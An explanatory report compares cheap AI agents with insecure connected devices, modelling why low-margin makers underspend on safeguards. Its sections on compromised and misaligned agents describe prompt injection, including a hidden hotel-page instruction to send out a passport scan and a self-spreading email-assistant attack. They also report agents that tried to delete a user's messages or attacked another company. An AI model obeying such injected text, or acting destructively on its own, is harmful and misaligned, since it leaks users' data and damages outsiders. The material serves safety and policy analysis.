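# Safeguards in cheap AI agents and the lessons of consumer device security law

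## What is being compared when cheap AI agents are likened to insecure connected devices?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment method, to reach a goal set by a user. A connected device is a consumer product that links to the internet, such as a camera, router, toy or television box. The comparison is based on the commercial history of connected devices, since the two have little in common technically. Companies sold millions of these devices at low prices, often with weak protection against intruders, and people who had never bought one suffered much of the damage. Several governments responded with minimum-security laws and labels. Cheap AI agents are now spreading too, and the worry is that their makers will skimp on protection in the same way.

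The usual faults of connected devices are mundane. *Artificial intelligence devices exposed admin pages*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, lists weak or default passwords, insecure settings pages and poor update mechanisms. It is describing smart assistants and AI toys, so the two product categories already overlap a little. Such faults give strangers access, sometimes by accident. *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a man who tried to steer his own robot vacuum remotely and ended up in control of 7,000 of them around the world.

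A botnet is a large number of machines that an attacker has taken over and commands together. Attackers commonly use botnets for DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines at once until real visitors can't get through. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that attackers in 2016 pooled poorly secured devices into "a gigantic hammer" and struck a major internet address provider, disrupting Twitter and other large sites. The devices belonged to the Mirai botnet. The owner of a hijacked camera may notice nothing, since the camera keeps filming. Economists call the harm from such attacks an external cost because it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer.

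Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) make the comparison explicitly in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, arguing that device makers added security as an afterthought and that makers of agents must not repeat the mistake. But they are writing about agents with bodies, such as drones, surgical robots and vehicles, and much of their concern is that these machines stay in service for years while AI models change in weeks. A browser assistant that updates itself overnight doesn't have that problem, at least not in the same form. For ordinary software agents, the comparison has to rest on the economics.

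### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that products sold in large numbers at low margins will carry too few protections when other people bear the harm. Protections are "too few" if spending another dollar on them would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, counting everyone's losses. Suppose a maker spends *s* per unit on protections, and the expected harm per unit, *H(s)*, falls as *s* rises, but by less with each further dollar. Some share *λ* of the harm comes back to the maker as refunds, lost sales, damages or fines. A profit-seeking maker will minimise *s + λH(s)*, so it will stop spending when another dollar no longer saves it a dollar. If *λ* is below 1, the maker stops too early. For example, a safeguard that costs $1 and prevents $3 of expected harm is worth having, but if only a fifth of the harm returns to the maker, installing it saves the maker only 60 cents, so the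 maker leaves it out.

That argument depends on *λ*, not on low margins or large numbers. Selling more copies multiplies the total harm, but it also spreads the cost of a safeguard that programmers write once, which counts against the hypothesis. Volume doesn't help with safeguards that cost money at every use, such as a second model that checks each action. Low margins matter indirectly. A company with little capital can't pay large damages, and one without a known brand has little reputation to lose, so both have a smaller *λ*. This link is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

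Writers on AI have made the general argument several times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that incentives for safeguards are weak where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that companies gain efficiency by deploying agents unverified, while society bears the costs or defers them. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither source measures how much any agent maker spends on safeguards.

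*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) writes the profit of a firm that builds on another company's model as its sales minus production costs, safety-related costs, the fee for access to the model, and its own spending on safety. The firms in its example are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Safety-related costs are the reputational losses and regulatory penalties that reach the firm, so the equation leaves out harm to a stranger who never complains. Even so, competition generally pushes these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may spend too little, so the weak link may be the supplier rather than the small firm using its model.

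### How an agent books a trip, and who supplies the parts

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) uses a program that books meetings to explain how an agent works. Booking a trip works the same way. Suppose a user types a request for a flight to Lisbon and two nights near the conference centre, for under $900.

The request goes first to the agent wrapper, the ordinary software around the model. The wrapper passes it to the model with descriptions of the available tools, which can search the web, open a page, read the calendar, send an email and pay with the stored card. The model itself can only produce text, so when the next step requires a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs in a special format. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, usually without showing the user. The cycle repeats,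 through calendar entries, flight listings and hotel pages, until the model writes an ordinary reply to the user.

The payment comes at some point in that cycle. The agent's permissions determine whether the wrapper can use the card, and up to what amount. A safeguard is a protection added around the model, such as a filter, a permission limit, a request for confirmation or a log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser carried on by itself once started.

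Alignment, as distinct from a safeguard, is how far an agent's behaviour matches what its user intends and respects the interests of others, including in situations nobody tested. An agent that picks a refundable fare because the calendar shows the conference is provisional is well aligned. An agent that invents a bereavement to get a hotel discount serves its user but fails to respect the hotel's interests.

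Different companies usually supply the different parts.

| Layer | Its job in the trip | Usual supplier | The cheap way to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the pages, picks the next step | Model provider | Pay by use, or download an open-weight model |
| Wrapper | Runs the cycle, calls the tools | Agent maker | Copy an open-source one |
| Tools | Search, calendar, email, payment | Agent maker, or outsiders through a marketplace | Take ready-made ones |
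| Permissions and safeguards | Spending limit, approval at checkout, log | Agent maker, with some filtering by the model provider | Omit them, or leave them to the user |
| Host | The machine on which the agent runs | Cloud company or user | Use the user's own computer |

OpenAI controls both the model and the wrapper of ChatGPT Agent, which is unusual. Almost all of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, run only on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers do much of the configuring. The wrapper can be free, because several makers publish theirs, including OpenAI for Codex and Google for Gemini CLI. Tools are also easy to add because, as Rescorla points out, each comes with its own description, so a maker can plug in a stranger's tool without adapting the model.

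Much of an agent's alignment comes from training the model, so a two-person company that rents a leading model gets the results of its provider's alignment work at no extra charge. The company can save money on the safeguards further down the table, which are permissions, confirmations, logs and the vetting of tools. An open-weight model is different because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Whoever runs it can leave out the provider's filters, and Rescorla notes that undoing the alignment training is fairly straightforward and reduces the model's ability only slightly.

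### Three meanings of "cheap"

People call an agent cheap when its user pays little, its maker earns little on it, or its model costs little to run. These conditions often go together, but they are separate and could affect the agent's protections differently.

A low price to the user is the easiest kind of cheapness to observe. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that it is most useful when it has access to the user's whole digital life. It is free to download, but a user who connects it to a commercial model still pays for that model, and may choose the most expensive one on the market.

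Providers publish price lists for their models and charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, with separate rates for input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective on August 31, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, then its top generally available model, and $1 and $5 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Chinese models are cheaper still. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports $1.32 per million output tokens at peak hours for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and half that off-peak.

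Because the model rereads a growing record at every step, the Lisbon trip might use 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices, that would cost $5 with Fable 5.1 and 50 cents with Haiku 4.5, before any discounts for rereading the same text. Hosting adds little, since Anthropic charges 8 cents for each hour that an agent session runs on its service. A maker who charges subscribers $20 a month would spend the whole fee on four trips with Fable 5.1 or forty with Haiku 4.5.

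Agent makers can have low margins because they keep only what remains after paying for the model and other costs, and they don't set the model's price. On August 13, 2026, DeepSeek announced that the peak-hour price of V4-Flash output would rise from $0.28 to $1.32 three days later. For a maker selling a flat subscription built on that model, the cost of peak-hour output more than quadrupled, and so did the cost of any safeguard that made extra calls to the model. Actual margins are hard to establish because agent makers seldom publish them and, as Rescorla notes, it is unclear how far model providers subsidise their prices.

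An agent can be cheap in one of these three senses without being cheap in the others. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* states that the company opened Haiku 4.5 to anyone on Claude.ai. That is a free product built on a small model, from a company with a large safety staff and a reputation to protect. A business agent could run on the same model and sell at a high price with a large profit margin. If either product had poor safeguards, low margins would not be the reason.

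### Compromised agents and misaligned agents

Suppose one of the hotel pages in the Lisbon example contains an invisible instruction to send the traveller's passport scan to a certain address before booking. This is prompt injection, text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. It works because the user's request and the hotel page reach the model as a single stream of text. Wrappers mark where one ends and the other begins, but the model doesn't reliably keep them separate. Rescorla cites a real case in which a researcher found hidden instructions for AI reviewers, such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW ONLY", in 18 scientific papers. The US standards agency NIST calls prompt injection aimed at agents "agent hijacking".

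An agent that obeys such a text is compromised. The most similar device is the robot vacuum that obeyed a man who should not have been able to control it. The compromise can also spread between agents, roughly as a botnet grows. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a hijacked email assistant that forwards the malicious text to all its user's contacts, whose assistants may then do the same.

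A misaligned agent does harm even without an attacker. Rescorla mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of its user, a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. Such agents can also harm outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* classes this as an accident. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the attack as its example of an external cost, in which one firm's agents impose losses on another firm.

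NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, distinguishes the risks from hostile data, from models that someone tampered with in training, and from models that take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise distinguishes attacks on agents from accidental harm by misaligned ones.

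Insecure devices offer evidence only about compromise. A camera can break, but it doesn't pursue a goal by means its owner would have forbidden. The history of passwords, patches and botnets therefore doesn't show whether makers will pay for alignment, or whether a law could make them. The comparison is closer for limits on what an agent can reach, which resemble device security much more than alignment training does. Rescorla recommends setting such limits and treating the model as if it were malicious, because no one knows how to rule out either compromise or misalignment. A $900 ceiling on the card holds whether the agent has read a poisoned web page or gone wrong on its own.

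### Where the hypothesis could fail

Makers of AI agents may have different incentives from makers of cameras. A camera's owner loses nothing when the camera joins a botnet, but a hijacked agent can reach its user's email and credit card. If the user is the main victim, more of the harm comes back to the maker through complaints and cancellations, so *λ* is larger than it was for cameras. Bad incentives also may not lead to bad products, since a small maker can rent a well-aligned model. Testing this requires comparing cheap agents with expensive ones and separating the effects of price, margin and model.

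The comparison also depends on how much harm agents have done so far, how much of it fell on strangers, and whether an attacker or the agent's own conduct caused it. The case for borrowing from device law depends on whether those laws made devices safer and whether their rules have any counterpart for agents. For example, an inspector can establish in minutes that a router ships with the password "admin", but no comparable check can establish that an agent will ignore the next instruction hidden in a hotel's web page.

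## Why did makers of cheap connected devices spend so little on security?

Giving every router its own password costs very little. RSM UK Consulting, in *Evidencing the Cost of the UK Government's Proposed Regulatory Interventions* (2020), judged the average cost to a maker "not significant". Yet in 2016 the Mirai botnet spread to a great many devices by trying a list of common usernames and passwords, such as "admin".

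Economists usually explain this neglect in two ways, and both can apply to the same device. One is that the harm is an external cost, meaning it falls on other people, so neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to prevent it. The other is that buyers can't tell a secure device from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for security even when it would protect them.

### Harm that falls on strangers

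The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson set out the argument about outsiders in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper published years before Mirai. The paper begins with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less. The American banks also spent less on security than the European ones but spent it more effectively, so liability seems to have changed what banks bought as well as how much they spent.

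Anderson took another example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers used hijacked computers to flood several well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer's owner might pay $100 for software that protected them, but would hardly pay $1 to stop the machine from attacking Amazon. Anderson later summarized the argument in *The Threat*: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break."

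The security technologist Bruce Schneier applied this reasoning to cheap devices in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing* (2016), a month after Mirai knocked out the internet address provider Dyn. He said the owners didn't care about the flaw because their cameras still worked, and the sellers didn't care because they had moved on to newer models. He called the result "a form of invisible pollution". He gave no data on what owners or sellers thought, but the owners seem to have lost little. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (DCMS, 2021), the British government's assessment of its planned device law, cites an estimate that the Dyn attack cost all the owners together about $115,000 in electricity and bandwidth.

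Some other harms fall on the device's owner, so the comparison with pollution doesn't fit them. An intruder can watch the owner's living room through the camera or open the smart lock. Owners have good reason to want protection against that, so harm to other people can't explain why makers failed to sell it to them.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can fail even when buyers want quality and would pay for it. In its used-car example, the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows *x*. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than *p* to them, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. To a buyer, these cars are worth on average 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. Nobody will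 buy at that price or any other, so no cars are sold.

The car owners in Akerlof's paper can only sell the car they have, but a camera maker can choose how good its cameras are. Akerlof addressed this case too, writing that when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group of sellers. A maker that spends another $3 per camera on security can't charge $3 more, because the box looks like every other box on the shelf. Printing "secure" on it doesn't help much, since a careless rival can print the same word.

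Akerlof's assumption that sellers know what they are selling fits the device trade badly. A company that buys finished cameras from a factory and adds its own logo may know no more about the software than the shopper does. That makes the problem worse, because even an honest seller can't vouch for the product.

Shoppers could find little information about the security of connected products. In January 2020, researchers at RSM UK Consulting examined 345 products from 164 makers, on 15 retailers' websites and in seven shops. They looked for information on default passwords, how outsiders could report a security flaw, and security updates. They found nothing on default passwords for any product, and no product had information on more than one of the three topics. The information on security updates, available for only a few products, never included an end date.

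| Type of product | Share with any security information | Share with information on any of the three basics |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 80% | 15% |
| Home assistants | 71% | 0% |
| Security cameras | 47% | 0% |
| Toys | 35% | 35% |
| Televisions | 10% | 7% |
| White goods | 10% | 0% |

These figures measure what sellers disclosed. A refrigerator with no security information may still have good security, and some products have no password to mention. The study therefore supports Akerlof's premise that buyers couldn't see quality, but it doesn't show that this caused makers to spend less on security.

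Better information for shoppers would help under only one of the two explanations. If they could inspect a camera's software as easily as its colour, they would probably pay something to stop strangers spying on their homes. But the computer owner in Varian's example still wouldn't pay to protect Amazon.

### A model of the maker's choice

The earlier formula, in which a maker minimises *s + λH(s)*, left the shape of the harm open. To get numbers from it, suppose that a device with no protection causes harm with probability *p₀*, that spending *s* on each unit lowers the probability to *p₀·exp(−ks)*, and that the harm, when it happens, costs *L*. The constant *k* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The maker bears a share *λ* of the harm, so it chooses *s* to minimise

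*s + λ·p₀·L·exp(−ks)*.

The maker keeps spending until another dollar saves it exactly a dollar, which happens when *λ·k·p₀·L·exp(−ks) = 1*. Solving for *s* gives

*s = ln(λ·k·p₀·L)/k*,

or zero if that number is negative. The best amount for society counts everyone's losses, so *λ* becomes 1 and the answer is *ln(k·p₀·L)/k*.

An illustrative case has a 5% chance of harm, a loss of $200 and *k* = 0.5 per dollar, which means each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by about 39%.

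| Maker's share of the harm | Spending per unit | Expected harm per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (best for society) | $3.22 | $2.00 | $5.22 |
| Half | $1.83 | $4.00 | $5.83 |
| A tenth | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The waste is only 61 cents per unit when a maker bears half the harm and spends too little on security, but it rises to $4.78 when the maker bears a tenth and spends nothing. Once the maker's share of the harm falls below *λ* = 1/(*k·p₀·L*), which here is one fifth, even the first cent of protection costs the maker more than it saves. This may be why so many devices had no protection at all, rather than the mediocre protection that a general tendency to underspend would suggest.

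Both standard explanations depend on *λ*. Strangers' losses reach the maker only through a court or regulator, and owners' losses reach it only if the owners notice the harm and know which product caused it.

Default passwords are harder for the model to explain because the fix was so cheap. Suppose that spending 10 cents per camera would cut the expected harm from $10 to $5. The maker should pay for the fix if it bears more than 2% of the harm. A maker that didn't make the fix must have borne almost none of the harm, not known about the flaw, or faced costs that the 10 cents doesn't include.

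### Where low margins come in

The solution does not depend on the camera's price. If a maker sells *Q* cameras at price *P*, and each costs *c* to produce, its profit is *Q·(P − c − s − λ·p₀·L·exp(−ks))*. Changing *P* or *c* changes the profit but not the value of *s* that maximizes it. As long as security has no effect on sales, a company that clears $1 on each camera would choose the same protection as one that clears $50. The margin starts to matter only if buyers notice differences in security and react to them, because each lost customer then costs the first company $1 and the second $50.

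Low margins still matter indirectly, partly because security has fixed costs. RSM UK Consulting estimated that setting up a way to report flaws would cost the average maker £1,938 in staff time, and that telling buyers how long updates would last would cost £17,631 a year. Together these costs come to about 2p a unit for a maker that sells a million units a year, and about £20 a unit for one that sells a thousand. Anderson noted that in markets with high fixed costs, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of making one more unit. A small maker in such a market has no obvious way to recover the £20 a unit.

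These estimates are rough, and probably low for the makers who matter most. Only 22 makers answered the survey, which ran during the first weeks of the pandemic, and most were larger companies that were more likely to meet the requirements already. The £1,938 is an average that includes makers who expected to do nothing. The £17,631 covers telling buyers how long a device will be supported, but not writing updates during that period, which could cost far more.

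Later evidence still suggests that the basics were affordable. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's technology ministry, found that makers considered the same three requirements "generally straightforward to implement", apart from the one on support periods. DCMS put the net cost of its planned law at £23.9 million a year for all businesses, including thousands of retailers. Over ten years, its central estimate was £212 million in costs and £7 billion in benefits. The benefits estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the law would halve cyber crimes involving these devices, but it includes only the gains to consumers, not those to the wider public. If the assumption is even roughly right, makers were spending too little to protect their own customers. Hidden quality can explain that, but external costs can't, because they fall on other people.

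Thin margins can also leave a company judgment-proof, the legal term for being unable to pay damages in full. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. He proved that under strict liability, where injurers must pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care. Above that level, injurers with more assets take more care.

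A botnet makes this worse because one flaw can expose every unit at once. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 of the cameras in the example, a single attack would hijack them all, and the law makes the company pay the full $200 for each. It would owe $20 million, but it can't pay more than it owns. Spending the first cent per camera on security costs the company $1,000 and lowers its expected payment by 0.025% of its assets, so it saves money only if it owns more than $4 million. A company with less would spend nothing, even though it would be liable for the full $20 million.

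Shavell found that negligence rules work better than strict liability on poor companies, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing under them. If the law in this example set proper care at $3.22 per camera, a company would meet the standard once it owned about $7.4 million. Under strict liability, the same company would spend only about $1.20 per camera.

The judgment-proof problem probably doesn't explain much of what happened before 2016. Schneier was still asking Congress to let companies like Dyn sue device makers, so rich makers probably weren't very afraid of such judgments either. The problem better explains why liability alone might not have led the cheapest makers to spend more on security.

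Some companies also escape liability because they have closed by the time the harm appears. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates injurers who can't pay from injurers whom nobody catches, two groups that earlier writers had often lumped together. A brand that closes after two years has no future sales to lose and leaves nobody to sue, however much money it made. An injured stranger would have had at least as much trouble getting answers from makers as DSIT's researchers did. The researchers listed 394 makers, hoped for up to 150 interviews and got 33, partly because most companies published no telephone number or email address, or only general ones. Some companies they reached were reluctant to admit that they didn't yet comply.

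### Factories, brands and old software

The way the industry makes and sells devices also kept *λ* low. Schneier described cheap devices that one company designs and builds offshore and others resell under their own names (white-labelling). Brands that buy the same hardware usually get the same firmware, the software built into the device, so a single flaw can affect many brands. Customers complain to the brand because they have never heard of the factory that wrote the code. Of the 18 makers who told RSM UK Consulting where their foreign suppliers were, 17 used suppliers in China.

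Many of the devices also had no way to receive an update. Anderson had described a common strategy among software companies as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered it rational where being first attracts other users and developers, which applied more to Windows than to webcams. The strategy also helps customers only if version 3 reaches the machine they already own. A camera that can't be updated keeps the software it shipped with, and Schneier estimated that video recorders last a decade. DCMS cites a 2020 version of Mirai that exploited nine flaws, one of which had been public knowledge since 2013.

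Selling online made it easy for small brands to come and go. DSIT found that 88% of 416 brands were sold on marketplaces such as Amazon and 45% in other companies' physical shops, and it reported that companies entered and left the market relatively quickly. But at least 37% of the makers on its list had 250 or more employees, while 28% had fewer than 50. DCMS, using different data, had estimated that 72% of makers were small. DSIT suspected that many of the makers it lacked data on were also small, so it is unclear how much of the market short-lived brands made up.

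### Makers who did invest

If this account is right, makers who expected to suffer from the harm themselves should have spent more on security. Schneier contrasted makers of cheap devices with the big computer and smartphone companies, which employed security experts and sent out updates. High prices alone don't seem to explain the difference. Televisions, kitchen appliances and white goods were the most expensive group in RSM UK Consulting's study, at an average of £736, yet shoppers could find security information for only 10% of the televisions and white goods.

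A famous brand was not enough to ensure disclosure either. Akerlof thought that brand names counteract uncertainty about quality because they let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again. Samsung and LG had such names and were among the main makers of both televisions and white goods. Samsung is also one of the largest phone makers, so the same reputation was at stake in categories with very different levels of disclosure.

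The difference probably depends on whom poor security harms. A phone holds its owner's messages, photographs and bank details, and the owner will choose another phone within a few years. A television that joins a botnet does its owner almost no harm. RSM UK Consulting noticed that much of the security information it found was about encryption and personal data, so sellers were advertising protection for the buyer. It attributed this emphasis to publicity about privacy law and data breaches. The comparison covers what sellers chose to mention, so it is weaker evidence about what they spent.

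The manufacturer's size also mattered, as the fixed costs would suggest. RSM UK Consulting describes an earlier study of 270 devices in which the products with the most detail about security came from large manufacturers. A large manufacturer also expects to still be in business when customers complain. The American banks in Anderson's example had a simpler reason to invest in security, because the law made them liable for the losses.

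The decline of default passwords is the best sign that makers can improve security without being forced to. By March 2020, four years before Britain's device law took effect, only one of the 17 makers who answered RSM UK Consulting's question about default passwords still used them, and only on a small share of its products. Several companies that had already dropped them said they had absorbed the cost as part of earning customers' trust. But five of the 22 makers in the survey didn't answer the question, perhaps out of embarrassment, and DCMS reports that 253 investigations by the consumer group Which? found default passwords in about a tenth of the devices tested. The government had published a code of practice against such passwords in 2018 and consulted on a law in 2019. All 16 makers who answered a question about the code had heard of it, so they may have been preparing for regulation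 as much as responding to customers.

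## Do makers of cheap AI agents face the same incentives?

If an AI agent deletes a user's folder of photographs, its maker will probably hear about it the same day. Owners of hijacked cameras had little reason to complain, so agent makers will probably be more careful than camera makers were. But makers are still rarely affected by strangers' losses, and every extra check on an agent's work adds computing costs, a running expense that cameras never had.

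The formula for cameras still applies to cheap AI agents. The maker minimises *s + λ·p₀·L·exp(−ks)*, where *s* is now spending per subscriber and *λ* is still the maker's share of the harm.

### Who bears the harm, and who notices it

For an agent, *λ* is a weighted average of the maker's share of losses to users and to strangers. Suppose that users suffer 70% of the expected harm and strangers 30%, and that through cancellations and refunds the maker bears 30% of users' losses but only 2% of strangers' losses. Then *λ* is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.22. If a camera's owner suffers only 10% of the harm, *λ* is about 0.05 at the same rates. In the numerical example for cameras, a maker spent nothing once its share fell below one fifth, so this agent maker would spend a little and the camera maker nothing. The percentages are invented, but they show how much a maker's spending can depend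 on whether the user is the main victim.

The maker can also protect one group and neglect the other. A cap on card payments mostly protects the user, while a cap on outgoing emails mostly protects strangers. If each kind of harm were as large as the harm in the camera example, the maker would spend 81 cents per subscriber on protecting users and nothing on protecting strangers.

Users' losses hurt the maker only if users notice them and blame the product. Users do notice lost files, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. But in 80 of them the agent was running with automatic approval, usually because the user had turned off its requests for permission. The maker can then say the user accepted the risk, so letting users turn off these requests may lower *λ* even when the harm is obvious.

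A successful prompt injection is harder to notice. The traveller gets the flight and the hotel, and sees no sign that the passport scan has gone to a stranger. Users also can't see clearly what they are paying for. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyses posts by OpenClaw users, found that bills didn't show which of the agent's actions had cost money. One user complained of messages that used more than 100,000 input tokens even when the user had typed only "test". A buyer who can't tell what the tokens were used for is unlikely to know whether any went towards a safety check.

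### What each kind of protection costs

Protections for agents fall into three groups that require very different resources. The model provider pays for alignment training once, and the training carries over to every product built on the model. Runtime safeguards, such as filters and second models that review each action, use computing power on every task. Friction, such as asking the user to confirm a payment, uses almost no computing power but takes the user's time.

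That makes alignment training the best value for a small maker. But as Tsoy's model suggested, the provider may spend too little on it because much of the benefit goes to other firms and their customers.

Published figures for the computing that runtime safeguards use vary widely. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers added 23.7% to computing. These were separate models that checked conversations for dangerous requests and answers, mainly about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that this overhead and the system's needless refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the first version. So an overhead of about a quarter was an obstacle even for a company that sells expensive models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing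 in some launches, which is equivalent to adding up to about 19% to the computing used for everything else.

| Safeguard | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| Small Claude model filtering a larger one, reported by Anthropic | About 25% |
| First constitutional classifiers | 23.7% |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, highest reported share | About 19% |
| Newer constitutional classifiers | About 1% |

The drop to 1% came mostly from reusing work the model had already done. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple calculation on them that estimates whether the exchange is harmful. In the newer system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, for example, that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

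A company that rents a model over the internet can't add its own probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. The provider can, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, but someone still has to train and test the probe. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer system. The safeguard with the lowest cost per task therefore had a large fixed cost, which favours big companies.

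A small maker that rents its model has to use whatever checks the provider includes or run a separate filter. OpenAI has released its safeguard models for anyone to download, so the maker doesn't have to train one but must still pay for the computing. The cheaper the agent's own model, the larger the filter's share of the bill. The earlier Lisbon trip used 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. A filter that reread the same input at Claude Haiku 4.5's list price would cost about 40 cents. That would add 8% to the agent's $5 cost with Claude Fable 5.1, but 80% to its 50-cent cost with Haiku itself. Before its August 2026 price rise, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash. At those prices, the agent's work on the whole trip would have cost about 6 cents, less than a sixth of the price of the filter. A better-designed filter would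 read each new page once and cost much less, but it would still need to be far smaller than the model it guards.

### Confirmation prompts

Permission prompts cost the maker little, but they may not protect users well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

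Anthropic benefits commercially from agents that run without interruption, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found more vigilance. People who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Letting people write their own rules in advance didn't help. In the first randomised sample, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the ordinary prompts did.

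The number of prompts seems to matter a lot. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic told a US government consultation that "approval fatigue" was a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Microsoft argued that agents should ask people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. For the trip, the agent would ask the user before paying for the hotel, but not before opening its website.

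This makes it hard to judge how well friction protects users. A maker that removes most of its prompts may be removing a working safeguard or one that had already stopped working. The removal matters less if the maker replaces the prompts with another check.

### A $20 subscription

A maker might charge $20 a month for an agent running on Haiku 4.5. If each subscriber gives the agent 30 tasks a month the size of the Lisbon trip, at 50 cents each, the model costs $15. Hosting, card fees and support cost another $2, which leaves the maker $3 per subscriber. The fee, the number of tasks and the $2 are assumptions.

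| Safeguard's extra computing | Cost per subscriber per month | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.00 |
| 1% | $0.15 | $2.85 |
| 10% | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 25% | $3.75 | −$0.75 |

If a maker's profit is 20% of its costs, a safeguard that adds 1% to those costs barely reduces the profit, while one that adds 10% halves it. With a safeguard that adds 25%, the maker loses money on every subscriber unless it raises the price, and its rivals' customers may not see why they should pay more for a filter.

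Fifty cents per task is a realistic cost. *ClawBench* (2026), a test on everyday online tasks, found that the Chinese model GLM-5 cost an average of $0.64 per task and completed 24% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33% at about 12 times the cost. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), the model fees for each personal-assistant task ranged from $0.17 to $6.55. The maker also pays for failures. In *WildClawBench* (2026), one run with Claude Opus 4.6 scheduled calendar events perfectly for $1.40, while another cost $3.93 and scored zero on a bibliography task.

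The result depends heavily on how much each customer uses the agent. With 20 tasks a month, the model bill falls to $10 and the margin rises to $8, so even the safeguard that adds 25% to the bill leaves $5.50. Discounts for rereading the same text would also raise the margin. Under a flat fee, however, the heaviest users are the least profitable, so a maker would be most tempted to cut computing for them, even though they give the agent the most opportunities to do harm.

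Some makers avoid this cost pressure by having users pay the model provider directly, as OpenClaw does. The safeguard then costs the maker nothing to run, but it adds to a bill that users already find hard to understand, and they may turn it off.

### What a low-margin maker would cut

A maker in this position would save the most by switching to a cheaper model. At DeepSeek's prices before the August increase, the month's model bill would have been under $2 instead of $15. No safeguard in the table costs nearly as much as the $13 difference. Alignment training is therefore free only to a maker that has already decided to pay for a well-aligned model. Whether cheaper models are less well aligned has to be tested, but makers have a strong financial incentive to choose them.

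Runtime checks are the most tempting to cut of the protections that the maker adds itself. Suppose a 10% check and frequent prompts would protect users equally well, but the prompts would drive some customers away. The check takes half the maker's $3 margin, so the maker earns more with the prompts unless they drive away more than half its customers. A company charging $100 for the same service would keep $83 per subscriber, so it would earn more with the check once the prompts drove away about 2% of its customers.

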